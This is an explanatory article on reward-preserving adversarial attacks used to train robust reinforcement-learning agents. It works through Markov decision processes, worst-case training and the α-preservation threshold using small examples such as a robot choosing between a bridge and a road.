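# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents that preserve a fraction of achievable return

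## What is an attack on a reinforcement learning agent, and why would anyone limit it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying out actions and collecting numerical rewards. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots, vehicles and power grids, usually in simulation. An adversarial attack deliberately lowers the agent's reward by corrupting what it observes or changing how its surroundings respond to its actions. Attacks threaten deployed agents, but they are also used in training, because an agent that practises against an adversary can learn to cope with faulty sensors, hostile interference and the many small differences between the simulator and the real world. This training fails when the adversary is so strong that the task becomes impossible, since the agent then has nothing to learn from. *Reward-Preserving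 Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) introduced one remedy, the reward-preserving attack, which limits the adversary so that, in every situation, a chosen fraction of what the agent stands to lose remains achievable.

### The task without an attack

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) lists the standard components: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each possible next state after taking a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

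Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a river. Its states are the places it can be: the near bank, a narrow bridge, the far bank, and three points along a road that runs round the head of the river. On the near bank, its actions are stepping onto the bridge, setting off along the road, and staying put. Reaching the far bank earns a reward of 1, falling into the water earns −1, and either one ends the episode. Every other move earns 0.

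The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the discounted sum of the rewards it collects over an episode:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The bridge takes two moves, so with γ = 0.9 its return is 0.9. The road takes four moves, so its return is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

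A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or a probability for each action. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return after taking that action there and then following a stated policy. If the robot acts as well as possible afterwards, the Q-values on the near bank are 0.9 for the bridge, 0.73 for the road, and 0.81 for staying put, which delays the crossing by one step. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state, so it takes the bridge. You can fill in a table of Q-values by hand for a problem this small, but real tasks have far too many states, so a neural network called the critic learns to estimate the Q-values.

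All these figures describe the nominal environment, meaning the one without any attack.

### Two kinds of attack

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attacker: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, identifies two kinds of change as the most important for making agents robust. It omits changes to the reward function because an agent needs that function only while it is learning.

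An observation attack changes what the agent sees but not the true state. For example, a robot's sensors might report that it is in the middle of a bridge when it is ten centimetres left of the centre line. The attack does harm only if it changes what the robot does next, so it has no effect if the robot would drive straight ahead on either reading. Other examples include stickers that make a car's camera misread a road sign and falsified sensor readings in the control of a power grid.

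A dynamics attack changes how the environment moves from one state to the next. For example, a gust of wind pushes the robot sideways, or a plank is more slippery than it was in training. The robot may read its position perfectly and choose the right action, and still end up in the wrong place. An attack at a single step therefore alters everything that follows, whatever the agent decides. Dynamics can also change without an attacker, as when a robot trained in a simulator meets real friction or a motor responds a little late.

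Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, built one of the earlier observation attacks. In its simplest version, the attacker draws several small random disturbances of the current observation at each step and works out which action the agent would take in response to each. It scores those actions in the true state using the agent's own Q-values, then applies the disturbance that leads to the lowest score. Instead of searching randomly, a stronger version follows the network's gradient, the direction in which a small change of input most alters the output, towards the disturbance that makes the worst action most probable. Pattanaik and colleagues also trained agents on observations disturbed in this way and tested them in simulations with changed physical parameters such as friction and mass. These agents performed much better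 than agents trained without the attack, although those parameters had not varied during training.

### Training against the worst case

The uncertainty set, written B, contains all the perturbations the adversary is allowed to make. The magnitude η of a perturbation is its size in some stated norm. For an observation, this is typically the straight-line distance between the true reading and the false one. The radius of the set, η_B, is the largest magnitude allowed. The set can also represent ignorance about the environment. Grand-Clément notes that if an engineer has estimated the transition probabilities from a limited record of past moves, a natural uncertainty set contains every set of probabilities within some margin of the estimate, with a wider margin for moves that appear only a few times in the record.

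Adversarial training, in its standard form, looks for the policy that does best when the adversary does its worst:

max over π of [ min over ξ in B of E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ) ]

In the formula, π is the agent's policy, ξ is the adversary's attack, and E is the expected value when the agent follows π and the adversary applies ξ. The inner part gives the return left to a policy under the most damaging attack in the uncertainty set, and the outer part selects the policy for which that return is largest. This is a zero-sum game because the adversary gains exactly what the agent loses, and the literature on robust planning often calls the adversary "Nature". Large problems have too many policies and attacks to search them all, so the usual substitute is to train the agent together with a second learning program that produces perturbations for the situations the agent reaches.

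Suppose the adversary controls the wind, and its uncertainty set contains every probability p from 0 to η_B that the robot slips off the bridge. Crossing now succeeds with probability 1 − p and fails with probability p, so the Q-value of stepping onto the bridge falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × (1 − 2p). If η_B is 5 per cent, the worst case is 0.81, still better than the road's 0.73, so the max-min policy crosses. If η_B is 30 per cent, the worst case is 0.36, so the max-min policy takes the road. The policy switches at 9.5 per cent. The engineer picks η_B, the radius of the set, before training starts, and that choice determines which route the robot learns.

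### Why one strength does not fit all states

Adversarial training came to reinforcement learning from image classification, where it is easier to choose the radius, the bound on how much an attacker may change the input. A classifier assigns one label to each picture, and the attacker wants to cause any wrong label without the change being noticed. A small bound on pixel changes expresses that limit reasonably well, and a trainer can tune it for the whole data set at once. Pattanaik and colleagues point out that an agent, unlike a classifier, which has no worst label for a picture, has a worst action in each state, the one with the lowest Q-value.

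An agent's mistakes also carry forward. A wrong move puts the agent in a new state, its next decision starts from there, and further perturbations add to the first. How much a perturbation reduces the return therefore depends on what the agent can still do afterwards. If a robot misreads its position by ten centimetres on a road, its wheels go onto the grass and it steers back, but on a narrow bridge a perturbation of the same size in any norm puts it in the river. An early attack by Kos and Song (2017), as described by Pattanaik and colleagues, disturbed a game-playing agent only when its estimated value was above a threshold, on the reasoning that the best time to attack is when the agent is about to win.

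Schott and colleagues use the bridge example to motivate their limit. In open country, where many neighbouring states lead to much the same future, an adversary can wipe out nearly all the information in an observation and the agent can still recover. If the adversary does this when the agent is on the bridge, crossing becomes virtually impossible, even with unlimited training. The right conclusion depends on whether there is another route.

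Strong attacks are useful when the agent can avoid the bridge with little loss of return. Attacks near the bridge make the return on that route lower than on the road, so the agent learns to keep away from a place where a single fault would be fatal. The robot's nominal return drops by 0.17, from 0.9 to 0.73, but the wind no longer affects it, which is what one would want from a robust policy.

If the road is closed, the robot can complete its task only by crossing. When the wind makes it slip with a probability of 50 per cent, the expected return from crossing is zero, the same as staying on the bank forever. Above 50 per cent, crossing is worse than staying, so the max-min policy is to stay. An agent trained under these conditions learns to stay on the bank, and it will keep doing so even on calm days.

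An attack that is too strong can spoil training even before that point, and Schott and colleagues distinguish several ways this can happen. The agent may fail so consistently that it loses the feedback it needs to improve. For example, a robot that has never reached the far bank has never collected the reward of 1, so it cannot tell a good step onto the bridge from a bad one. The agent may also get stuck in a poor region of the state space. Finally, the attack may make the task unsolvable even for a policy perfectly adapted to it. More practice or a better learning algorithm might fix the first two problems but not the third, which is a property of the attacked environment.

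Weak attacks add little to training, because an agent whose experience hardly changes learns what it would have learned anyway. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) gives an example from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that researchers use as a standard test. When no adversary acted while the agent was gathering experience, the agent did well on clean observations but much worse under strong attack. Training on HalfCheetah tolerated an adversary that was active all the time, but training collapses more readily on some tasks than on others. On Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, the same paper also tests raising the adversary's strength gradually during training. Such a schedule adapts the attack to the stage of learning, but not to how much harm a mistake would do in a given situation.

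### An adversary that chooses afresh at every state

Most of the theory makes this difficulty worse by assuming that the uncertainty set is state-action rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose its perturbation for each state-action pair independently of its choices for the others. The set is called rectangular because it contains every combination of the perturbations allowed for each pair, just as a rectangle contains every combination of its allowed horizontal and vertical coordinates.

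The reason for assuming it is computational. Grand-Clément shows that for general uncertainty sets even the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard to compute, which puts it among problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the same kind of hardness as the reason why state-action rectangular sets are common practice. With such a set, a method known as robust value iteration solves the problem by repeating one update for every state s and action a:

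Q(s, a) ← min over P in B(s, a) of [ expected value, under P, of r + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state) ]

B(s, a) is the set of transition probabilities P that the adversary may impose at the state-action pair (s, a). The update uses the P in this set that is worst for the agent, given the current value estimates for the next states. The adversary's choice at one pair doesn't restrict its choice at any other, so the algorithm can handle each pair separately, and each round of updates multiplies the remaining error by at most γ.

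The drawback of rectangularity is that it gives the adversary unrealistic powers. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pendulum whose mass and rod length the designer does not know exactly. The adversary can give the pendulum a heavy weight and a short rod at one instant and a light weight and a long rod at the next. A policy that guards against such changes, which no real pendulum undergoes, becomes very conservative.

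In the robot's bridge example, letting an adversary choose the wind independently on each part of the bridge is enough to change the best decision. Suppose the bridge has two spans, the first exposed to the west wind and the second to the east wind, and an adverse wind causes a slip with probability 30 per cent. On any actual day the wind blows from only one side, so the robot gets across with probability 0.7 and falls with probability 0.3. Ignoring discounting, crossing is worth 0.4, and the robot should cross. A rectangular adversary can set a west wind on the first span and an east wind on the second, without making either wind stronger. The probability of getting across then drops to 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, crossing is worth −0.02, and the robot should stay at home.

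A slightly weaker assumption is that the set is s-rectangular, which means the adversary still chooses independently in each state, but its choices for different actions within a state may depend on one another. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust planning, reports that such sets generally give less conservative solutions. They would not help the robot on its two spans, because the spans are different states.

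This problem also matters outside theory, because much adversarial training with neural networks uses an adversary that observes the current state and picks a new disturbance at every step. Schott and colleagues observe that this makes the uncertainty effectively rectangular, even if nobody stated that assumption. They illustrate the result on a small grid where the agent starts in one corner and earns 1 for reaching a goal in another, while certain cells along the way end the episode with −1. Ordinary value iteration finds the way to the goal, but robust value iteration with a rather large uncertainty set produces a policy that avoids the path to the goal altogether. This is the same failure as the robot on the bank, though it is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice, since this is a toy case with a set chosen to bring the effect out. Schott and colleagues' survey also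 describes what happens with an extremely large set. The agent then has to do equally well in every possible environment, and training drifts towards a policy that gives every action the same probability.

Making η_B smaller weakens the adversary, but if all states share a single radius, that radius must be small enough for the most delicate one. If the robot has to cross the bridge, wind light enough for the bridge is too light for the robot to learn anything from it on the road. Other methods limit when the adversary may strike or how fast its perturbations may change. The reward-preserving limit restricts how far the adversary may lower the return that a well-adapted agent could still achieve from its current state. This limit applies only to the adversary used in training. A real attacker can ignore it, so any protection it gives must come from what the agent learned in training.

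## What exactly must the attack leave achievable?

The limit compares three Q-values for each state s and action a. All three assume that the agent acts as well as possible after taking a:

- Q_nom(s, a) is the value without an attack.
- Q_worst(s, a) is the value under the worst-case attack in the uncertainty set B.
- Q_ξ(s, a) is the value under ξ, the attack to be checked against the limit.

In their Definition 2.1, Schott and colleagues call ξ α-reward-preserving for the pair (s, a) if

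Q_ξ(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α × [ Q_nom(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ]

The expression in square brackets is the return gap, the most that the adversary could take from a well-adapted agent. The preservation fraction α is the share of that gap which must stay within reach. The right-hand side is a threshold, and it can also be written as a weighted average:

threshold(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q_worst(s, a) + α × Q_nom(s, a)

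Suppose the wind on the robot's bridge can cause a slip with any probability up to 30 per cent. Stepping onto the bridge is worth 0.9 without wind and 0.36 at worst, so the gap is 0.54, and with α = 0.5 the threshold is 0.63. Crossing with slip probability p is worth 0.9 × (1 − 2p), so the adversary may use any p up to 15 per cent. Setting off along the road is worth 0.73 however hard the wind blows on the bridge, so the gap there is zero and the limit allows any slip probability up to 30 per cent. The same α can therefore permit larger perturbations in one place than in another.

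At α = 0 the threshold equals the worst-case value, so every attack in B passes. At α = 1 it equals the nominal value, so an attack passes only if a well-adapted agent can still achieve that value. Some attacks still pass, such as a gale on a bridge that the robot has no reason to use.

### One pair at a time, or everywhere at once

Schott and colleagues write Ξ_α(s, a) for the set of attacks that pass at one state-action pair, and Ξ_α(Ω) for the set of attacks that pass at every pair in the environment Ω. Passing at every pair can be much harder than passing at the pair where the attack does its damage.

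On a calm day, staying put on the near bank for one step is worth 0.81 to the robot. Under the worst wind, the robot would wait and then take the road, which gives 0.9 × 0.729, or 0.656. With α = 0.5, the threshold for staying put is 0.733, so the robot must still be able to collect at least 0.815 from the bank after waiting. The road is worth only 0.729, so the bridge must be worth at least 0.815, which caps the slip probability at 4.75 per cent.

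A wind with a slip probability of 10 per cent therefore meets the requirement for stepping onto the bridge but not for staying put, so it belongs to Ξ_α for the bridge action but not to Ξ_α(Ω). The results differ because the road limits how much the robot can lose while it is still on the bank, which makes the gap narrow and keeps its midpoint close to the nominal value. Once the robot has committed to the bridge, the gap is wide and its midpoint is much lower.

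The thresholds are fairly easy to compute when the environment is small and fully known. Ordinary value iteration gives Q_nom and robust value iteration gives Q_worst, and each needs to run only once. But Schott and colleagues describe finding all the attacks that clear the thresholds as intractable, because it would mean solving a complete planning problem for every candidate attack.

### A share of the gap, not of the return

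If the nominal return is 100 and the worst case is 20, the gap is 80. With α = 0.6, the threshold is 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. If the rule instead preserved 60 per cent of the nominal return, the threshold would be 60.

The difference matters more when the adversary can do only moderate damage. If the nominal return is 100 and the worst case is 80, then α = 0.5 gives a threshold of 90. A "keep half the return" rule would set the threshold at 50, which would have no effect because every attack in B leaves at least 80.

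A share of the return also depends on where the designer put the zero of the reward scale. Grand-Clément notes that adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive factor, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward adds 100 to every return, so the nominal return rises from 100 to 200 and the worst case from 20 to 120. The gap is still 80 and the threshold for α = 0.6 moves from 68 to 168, so the same attacks pass. But a rule based on the share of the return would now accept every attack, because 60 per cent of 200 is 120, which is the new worst case.

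If we instead subtract 2 from every reward, the nominal return is −100 and the worst case is −180. A rule that the attack must preserve 60% of the nominal return would then require a return of −60, which is better than the agent can do without an attack, so no harmful attack could satisfy it.

The gap rule's threshold depends on the uncertainty set. With a nominal return of 100 and α = 0.5, the threshold is 90 if the worst case is 80, but 60 if a larger set lowers the worst case to 20. Two engineers who both choose α = 0.5 may therefore permit very different losses, and a reported α means little unless B is reported too. A fixed minimum return would avoid this dependence, but it has other problems.

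### Achievable return and achieved return

Q_ξ is the return of the best policy for the attacked environment, and an agent in training may be far from that policy. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the distance is as large as possible. The task has three states and two actions. The agent earns 1 at each step where it takes action 2 in state S1 or action 1 in state S2 or S3. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always takes the rewarded action has a return of 100 from any starting state.

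The adversary changes only what the agent sees. It shows S2 when the true state is S1, and S1 when the true state is S2 or S3. The agent takes the wrong action every time, and its return falls from 100 to 0.

An agent that knew about the false readings would take action 2 on seeing S2 and action 1 on seeing S1. These actions are right in every true state, so it would still collect 100. Because the attack leaves the achievable return unchanged, it meets the requirement at every α, including 1, even though the current agent collects nothing.

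The limit deliberately sets a minimum for the return the agent could learn to achieve, but not for its current return. Among the attacks that meet this limit, Schott and colleagues' adversary picks the one that lowers the current agent's return most. An attack that makes the current agent fail but leaves a good response available is useful for training because the agent can learn that response.

The same three states also show a difficulty with Q_worst for observation attacks. Suppose the adversary chooses its false readings after seeing the agent's policy. Always taking action 1 then gives 0 from S1 and 100 from S2 and S3. Tossing a coin in every state gives 50 from each, because false readings cannot affect an agent that ignores them. Neither policy is better from every state. Zhang and colleagues use this example to prove that, when each policy faces its own worst adversary, there may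 be no memoryless policy that is best from every state. Definition 2.1 assumes a single best policy. That is safe for dynamics attacks with a state-action rectangular set, but for observation attacks Q_worst needs a further convention, such as a separate best policy for each starting state.

Memory matters for Q_ξ as well. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that an agent facing a fixed observation adversary has a partially observable problem, because one reading may no longer identify the state, though a history of readings and actions may narrow it down. In their grid example, the adversary can report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one, which repeatedly drives an agent trained without attacks into a trap. They used a planner for partially observable problems to compute a robust, history-dependent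 policy against the same adversary.

Schott and colleagues define policies as functions of the current state alone. Read strictly, their limit excludes an attack that only an agent with memory could withstand. Allowing policies with memory can only raise the achievable return, so more attacks would satisfy the limit.

### Distortions that an agent can undo

An adapted agent can undo any distortion of its observations that is both known and invertible. Suppose a position sensor always reads 10 centimetres too far to the right. A robot that knows this subtracts 10 centimetres and drives as before, and it could do the same if the error were 10 metres. It can still achieve the nominal return, so the attack satisfies the limit at every α, however large the distortion. In theory, the limit therefore restricts only observation attacks that destroy information the agent needs.

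An attack destroys such information when true states that require different actions produce the same reading. If the adversary reports "centre of the bridge" whether the robot is 10 centimetres to the left or to the right, the robot cannot tell from the reading which way to steer. Random errors can have the same effect. If the sensor adds or subtracts 10 centimetres with equal probability at each step, a reading of zero may mean the robot is on either side.

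A constant error of +10 or of −10 centimetres would pass at α = 1, but randomly alternating between the two may fail. A blend of permitted attacks is therefore not always permitted. Schott and colleagues similarly note that the most damaging attacks within the limit typically do not form a convex set, so a weighted average of two of them can fall outside the set.

Two of the observation attacks they test use randomness. One shifts the reading in a random direction, and the other pushes the agent towards a randomly chosen action. The attack in their main experiments is deterministic once the magnitude is set. It shifts the reading x by a length η in a direction A(x) computed from that reading, so the agent sees x + ηA(x). Two different readings x and y can look the same to the agent only if the distance between A(x) and A(y) equals the distance between x and y divided by η. If the direction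 always changes more slowly than that from one reading to another, no two readings look the same, and an agent that knew the rule could in principle undo the shift. Such an attack could severely reduce an unprepared agent's return and still count as perfectly reward-preserving. The practical method is stricter because it measures the return of a reference policy, a slowly updated copy of the agent, which has not learned to undo every distortion.

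Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, put a number on what hidden information costs. They study a different threat, in which an attacker falsifies the environment that the agent sees in training and the agent then has to act in the true one. A victim that knows about a deterministic falsification can potentially reverse it, they argue, whereas a suitably random one guarantees a loss. Let X be the true environment, one of N possibilities, and let Y be the environment that the agent saw. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the number of bits of uncertainty about X that remain once the agent has seen Y. If each environment has its own optimal policy, and any other policy costs at least ε, then

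expected loss ≥ ε × [ H(X|Y) − 1 ] / log₂ N

If the agent can invert the falsification, H(X|Y) is zero and the formula gives no guaranteed minimum loss. If there are 16 equally likely environments and the attack reveals nothing about which is real, H(X|Y) is 4 bits and the expected loss is at least 0.75ε. In one of Lu and colleagues' numerical examples, the attack hid which of two equally likely environments was real, and the agent's best response lost about 44 per cent of the optimal value.

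They also describe an attacker who secretly draws a random relabelling of the states and applies it throughout training. Every relabelling is invertible, but the agent does not know which one the attacker drew. Definition 2.1 assumes the adapted policy fully knows the attack, so whether this attack meets the definition depends on what counts as the attack. If one relabelling stays in force throughout training and testing, the agent can learn it by trial and error, and the attack passes at α = 1. If the attacker draws a new one for every episode, the agent loses return while working it out each time, and the attack may well fail.

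The same is true of some dynamics attacks. A robot with strong enough motors can steer against a steady crosswind without losing any return, so the limit doesn't restrict that wind either.

### Why mixing the two environments does something else

The threshold is a weighted average of two returns. Schott and colleagues warn against reading it as a weighted average of two environments, with weight α on the nominal transition probabilities and 1 − α on the worst-case ones. Such a mixture stays close to the nominal environment, but it doesn't guarantee any particular share of the gap between the two returns.

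Two tasks with two states each show how far it can miss. Both use γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5.

In the first, a machine is either working or broken. It earns 1 for each step it starts in working order, and nothing once it has broken. Nominally it never breaks, so its return is 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10. In the worst case it breaks during the first step, so its return is 1. In an equal mixture of the two, it has a 50 per cent chance of breaking at each step, so its return is 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or 1.82.

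In the other task, a robot is either outside a door or inside. Getting in earns 1 and ends the episode, while a failed try earns nothing and leaves the robot outside to try again. In the nominal case, the first try succeeds and the return is 1. In the worst case, the door always jams and the return is 0. In an equal mixture of the two, each try succeeds with probability 50 per cent, so the return is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or 0.91.

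| | Machine that can break | Door that can jam |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal return | 10 | 1 |
| Worst-case return | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Return in the equal mixture | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| Share of the gap that the mixture leaves | 9% | 91% |
| Strongest attack within the limit | breaks it in 9% of steps | jams it in 91% of tries |

A breakdown is permanent, so even a moderate chance of one at each step soon eliminates future return, while a jammed door only causes delay. The mixture applies half of the worst case to both. Under the reward-preserving limit, the maximum probability of jamming is roughly ten times that of breaking.

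In both of these tasks some attack meets the threshold exactly, but this is not true in general, because the thresholds for different state-action pairs may be inconsistent with each other. With α = 0.5, the thresholds on the robot's near bank are 0.63 for the bridge, 0.729 for the road and 0.733 for staying put. Staying put leaves the robot in the same place one step later, so in any real environment it is worth 0.9 times the best action available on the bank. The highest of the three values is 0.733, so staying put would have to be worth 0.66 instead. No strength of wind on the bridge can produce this set of Q-values. Schott and colleagues state more generally that the interpolated values usually do not satisfy the Bellman equations of any environment, which relate each Q-value to those of the next state.

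The threshold is what an agent would earn if, right after committing to an action, it learned whether the rest of the episode would be nominal (with probability α) or under the worst-case attack. A robot that waits on the bank and then hears a reliable forecast can take the bridge on calm days and the road on windy ones, which is worth 0.815 on average. Without a forecast, it has to pick one route for both kinds of day. Each threshold is therefore a minimum, and an attack that leaves one action exactly at its minimum may have to leave another well above its own. For example, a 4.75 per cent wind just meets the threshold for waiting, but stepping onto the bridge is then worth 0.815, compared with a threshold of 0.63.

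The thresholds do fit together if the worst-case attack is equally ruinous everywhere. Suppose Q_worst has the same value, R_min, at every pair. Schott and colleagues show that the thresholds are then the optimal Q-values of the nominal task with each reward r replaced by

αr + (1 − α)(1 − γ)R_min

If R_min is 0 and α is 0.5, this halves every reward. The thresholds on the near bank become 0.45 for the bridge, 0.36 for the road and 0.405 for staying put, and 0.405 is indeed 0.9 × 0.45. Here the thresholds rank the three actions in the same order as the nominal values, but this doesn't hold in general.

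However, the algebra describes a task with smaller rewards, and the adversary can change only transitions or observations. To reach all the thresholds at once, it needs an uncertainty set that includes changes that imitate the smaller rewards, such as diverting half of all arrivals at the far bank into a dead end where the agent earns no reward.

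## How does the limit change which behaviour is best for the agent?

An agent can adapt to an attack by keeping to its usual route and learning to recover from perturbations, as when a robot steers back to the middle of the bridge after a gust. Schott and colleagues call this local robustness. The agent can also switch to a route where perturbations do less harm, such as the road instead of the bridge, which they call global robustness. The preservation fraction α affects which of these an agent learns, because it sets how far the adversary may lower the value of each action, and a well-trained agent takes the action that is worth most under the attack.

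An agent without global robustness can lose much of its return. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022) opens with a small example in which the best policy does much worse when the transition probabilities change slightly. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves that the loss can be within a constant factor of the largest possible. Its uncertainty set contains only the nominal environment and one alternative. In the worse of the two, the policy that is best in the nominal environment falls short of the robust policy by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − γ), and no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ) if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

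### When does the safer action win?

Suppose an agent has to choose between two routes. The risky route is worth 10 without an attack and 0 in the worst case. The safe route is worth 8 without an attack and 5 in the worst case. If the adversary pushes each route down exactly to its threshold, the values are:

| α | Risky route | Safe route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | safe |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6.8 | safe |
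| 0.8 | 8 | 7.4 | risky |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | risky |

To find where the preference switches, let a be the nominally better action and b the safer one, and define

- N = Q_nom(a) − Q_nom(b), what the safer action costs without an attack
- W = Q_worst(b) − Q_worst(a), what it gains in the worst case.

Subtracting the threshold of a from the threshold of b gives (1 − α)W − αN. This is positive, and the safer action wins, when

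W > [ α / (1 − α) ] × N

For the two routes, N is 2 and W is 5, so the safe route is better if 5(1 − α) > 2α, which means α is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

Someone who had to choose a route in advance, believing that conditions would be nominal with probability α and as bad as possible otherwise, would follow the same rule. Choosing α = 0.8 therefore means comparing routes as if the worst case had a 20% chance of occurring. The agent then takes the risky route, which earns 10 under nominal conditions instead of the safe route's 8. But if the worst case occurs after deployment, the agent earns 0 instead of the 5 it would have earned on the safe route.

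The factor α/(1 − α) grows quickly as α approaches 1, from 1 at α = 0.5 to 4 at 0.8, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. At high α, the agent leaves its preferred route only for an alternative with almost the same return.

### The correction term

The adversary can't always push every action exactly to its threshold. Write ε(s, a) for the slack, the amount by which the value under the attack exceeds the threshold. The safer action then wins when

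W > [ α / (1 − α) ] × N + [ ε(a) − ε(b) ] / (1 − α)

Schott and colleagues print this correction with the opposite sign. That seems to be a slip in the last step of their proof, because the line before it leads to the sign used here. This sign also makes sense because slack on the safer action raises that action's value under attack, which should make a switch easier.

Schott and colleagues argue that the correction shrinks in proportion to the radius of the uncertainty set. But the return gaps shrink in the same way, and the slack can be as large as 1 − α times the gap, so a small radius doesn't make the correction negligible compared with the effect it corrects. They also warn that small changes can have amplified effects in dangerous areas, and that their estimate is only approximate if the adversary's choices at different state-action pairs depend on one another.

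In the river example, the correction reverses the robot's best choice. The bridge is worth 0.9 nominally and 0.36 under the worst wind, while the road is worth 0.729 in both cases, so N is 0.171 and W is 0.369. At α = 0.5, the road is better under the simple rule, which omits the correction. But if the attack must also meet the threshold for staying put on the bank, the wind can't cause a slip more than 4.75 per cent of the time. The bridge is then still worth about 0.815, which is 0.185 above its own threshold. The right-hand side of the full condition becomes 0.171 + 0.185/0.5, or about 0.54. W is smaller than this, so the robot should still cross the bridge. With the printed sign, the formula would wrongly favour the road.

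Changing α doesn't help. Consider any action that leads to a state s with certainty, earns nothing on the way and is out of the adversary's reach, as staying put is. Its value is γ times the best value available at s, whichever environment the agent is in. The limit on that action therefore requires

best value at s under the attack ≥ (1 − α) × best worst-case value at s + α × best nominal value at s

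On the near bank, the right-hand side is 0.729 + 0.171α. The road is worth 0.729, so the bridge must be worth more than the road for any α above zero. If the limit applies at every pair, the robot has no reason to take the road.

With the two routes, the outcome is less clear-cut. Suppose the agent reaches the fork by a move that the adversary can't disturb. The best route at the fork must then be worth at least 5 + 5α. Above α = 0.6 this exceeds 8, so only the risky route can supply it, although the thresholds favour the safe route up to 0.71. At α = 0.5 the requirement is 7.5, and the adversary can meet it in two ways:

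- leave the risky route at 7.5 and push the safe route down to its threshold of 6.5, which teaches the agent to take the risky route
- leave the safe route at 7.5 and push the risky route down to its threshold of 5, which teaches the agent to take the safe route.

Both attacks leave the agent an achievable return of 7.5 when it reaches the fork. An adversary that always targets the agent's current route would switch attacks each time the agent changed route, and could drive it back and forth.

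### An adversary that can ruin everything

Suppose the uncertainty set is so large that the worst case leaves the same lowest return, R_min, after every action in every state. No action is then safer than any other, so W is zero. If the attack also reaches every threshold, the slack is zero and the condition for a switch becomes 0 > [α/(1 − α)] × N. This can't hold when N is positive, so the nominally better action stays better at every α above zero.

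Schott and colleagues reach the same conclusion through the rescaled rewards described earlier. Write T(s, a) for the threshold, which is now (1 − α)R_min + αQ_nom(s, a). Replacing each Q_nom in the nominal Bellman equation by (T − (1 − α)R_min)/α and rearranging gives

T(s, a) = expected value of [ αr + (1 − α)(1 − γ)R_min + γ × (highest T in the next state) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the nominal task with every reward scaled and shifted, so by Grand-Clément's rule the best policy for the nominal task is still best here.

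This algebra is correct, but Schott and colleagues conclude that the strongest permitted attacks reach the thresholds. That doesn't follow, because their adversary can't change the rewards.

A simple case shows that the gap in the proof matters. Action a is worth 10 and action b is worth 8, and without the limit the adversary could reduce either to 0 by blocking it. It can block a with any probability, but it must either block b completely or leave it alone. At α = 0.5, the adversary must leave a worth at least 5 and b worth at least 4. It can block a half the time, which lowers its expected value to 5. Blocking b would reduce it to 0, which the limit forbids, so b stays at 8. The agent therefore prefers b under the limit, even though both actions have the same worst case without it.

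A dynamics attack closes the gap if it can send the agent, from any state and after any action, to a dead end that is worth R_min, with a probability it can tune for each pair separately. Take R_min to be 0, with no negative rewards, and suppose a nominal move leads to one definite next state s′. Let V_nom(s′) be the best nominal return from there. If being diverted also costs the agent the reward r for the move, the adversary reaches the threshold by diverting it with probability

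q = (1 − α) r / [ r + γ α V_nom(s′) ]

When a move earns nothing, q is zero, so the adversary interferes only where the agent would collect a reward. If the agent gets its whole reward on arrival and the episode then ends, V_nom(s′) is zero and q is 1 − α. If a machine earns 1 at every step for ever, with γ = 0.9, its nominal return is 10, q is about 9 per cent, and its return under the attack is 5, half the nominal return. No permitted attack can push the value of a state-action pair below its threshold, so an attack that reaches every threshold is the strongest possible at every pair, and the actions keep their nominal ranking.

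Enlarging the uncertainty set to be cautious can make the agent less inclined to choose the safe route, because the extra attacks reduce or remove the difference between the routes in the worst case. In the example with two routes, the safe route is better for α below 0.71 when its worst case is 5. If a larger set lowers its worst case to 2, it is better only for α below 0.5, and if its worst case falls to 0, it is never better.

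The large-set result has little relevance to most observation attacks. Even if an adversary hides every observation, the agent can still collect whatever return is available by acting blindly. A robot can collect more this way in an open field than on a bridge, so the worst case depends on its surroundings.

### Robust value iteration, step by step

The worst-case values in the thresholds come from robust value iteration, which starts with every Q-value at zero and replaces the whole table at the end of each round. With a slip probability of up to 30 per cent and γ = 0.9, the robot's values on the near bank develop as follows:

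| Round | Step onto the bridge | Set off along the road | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

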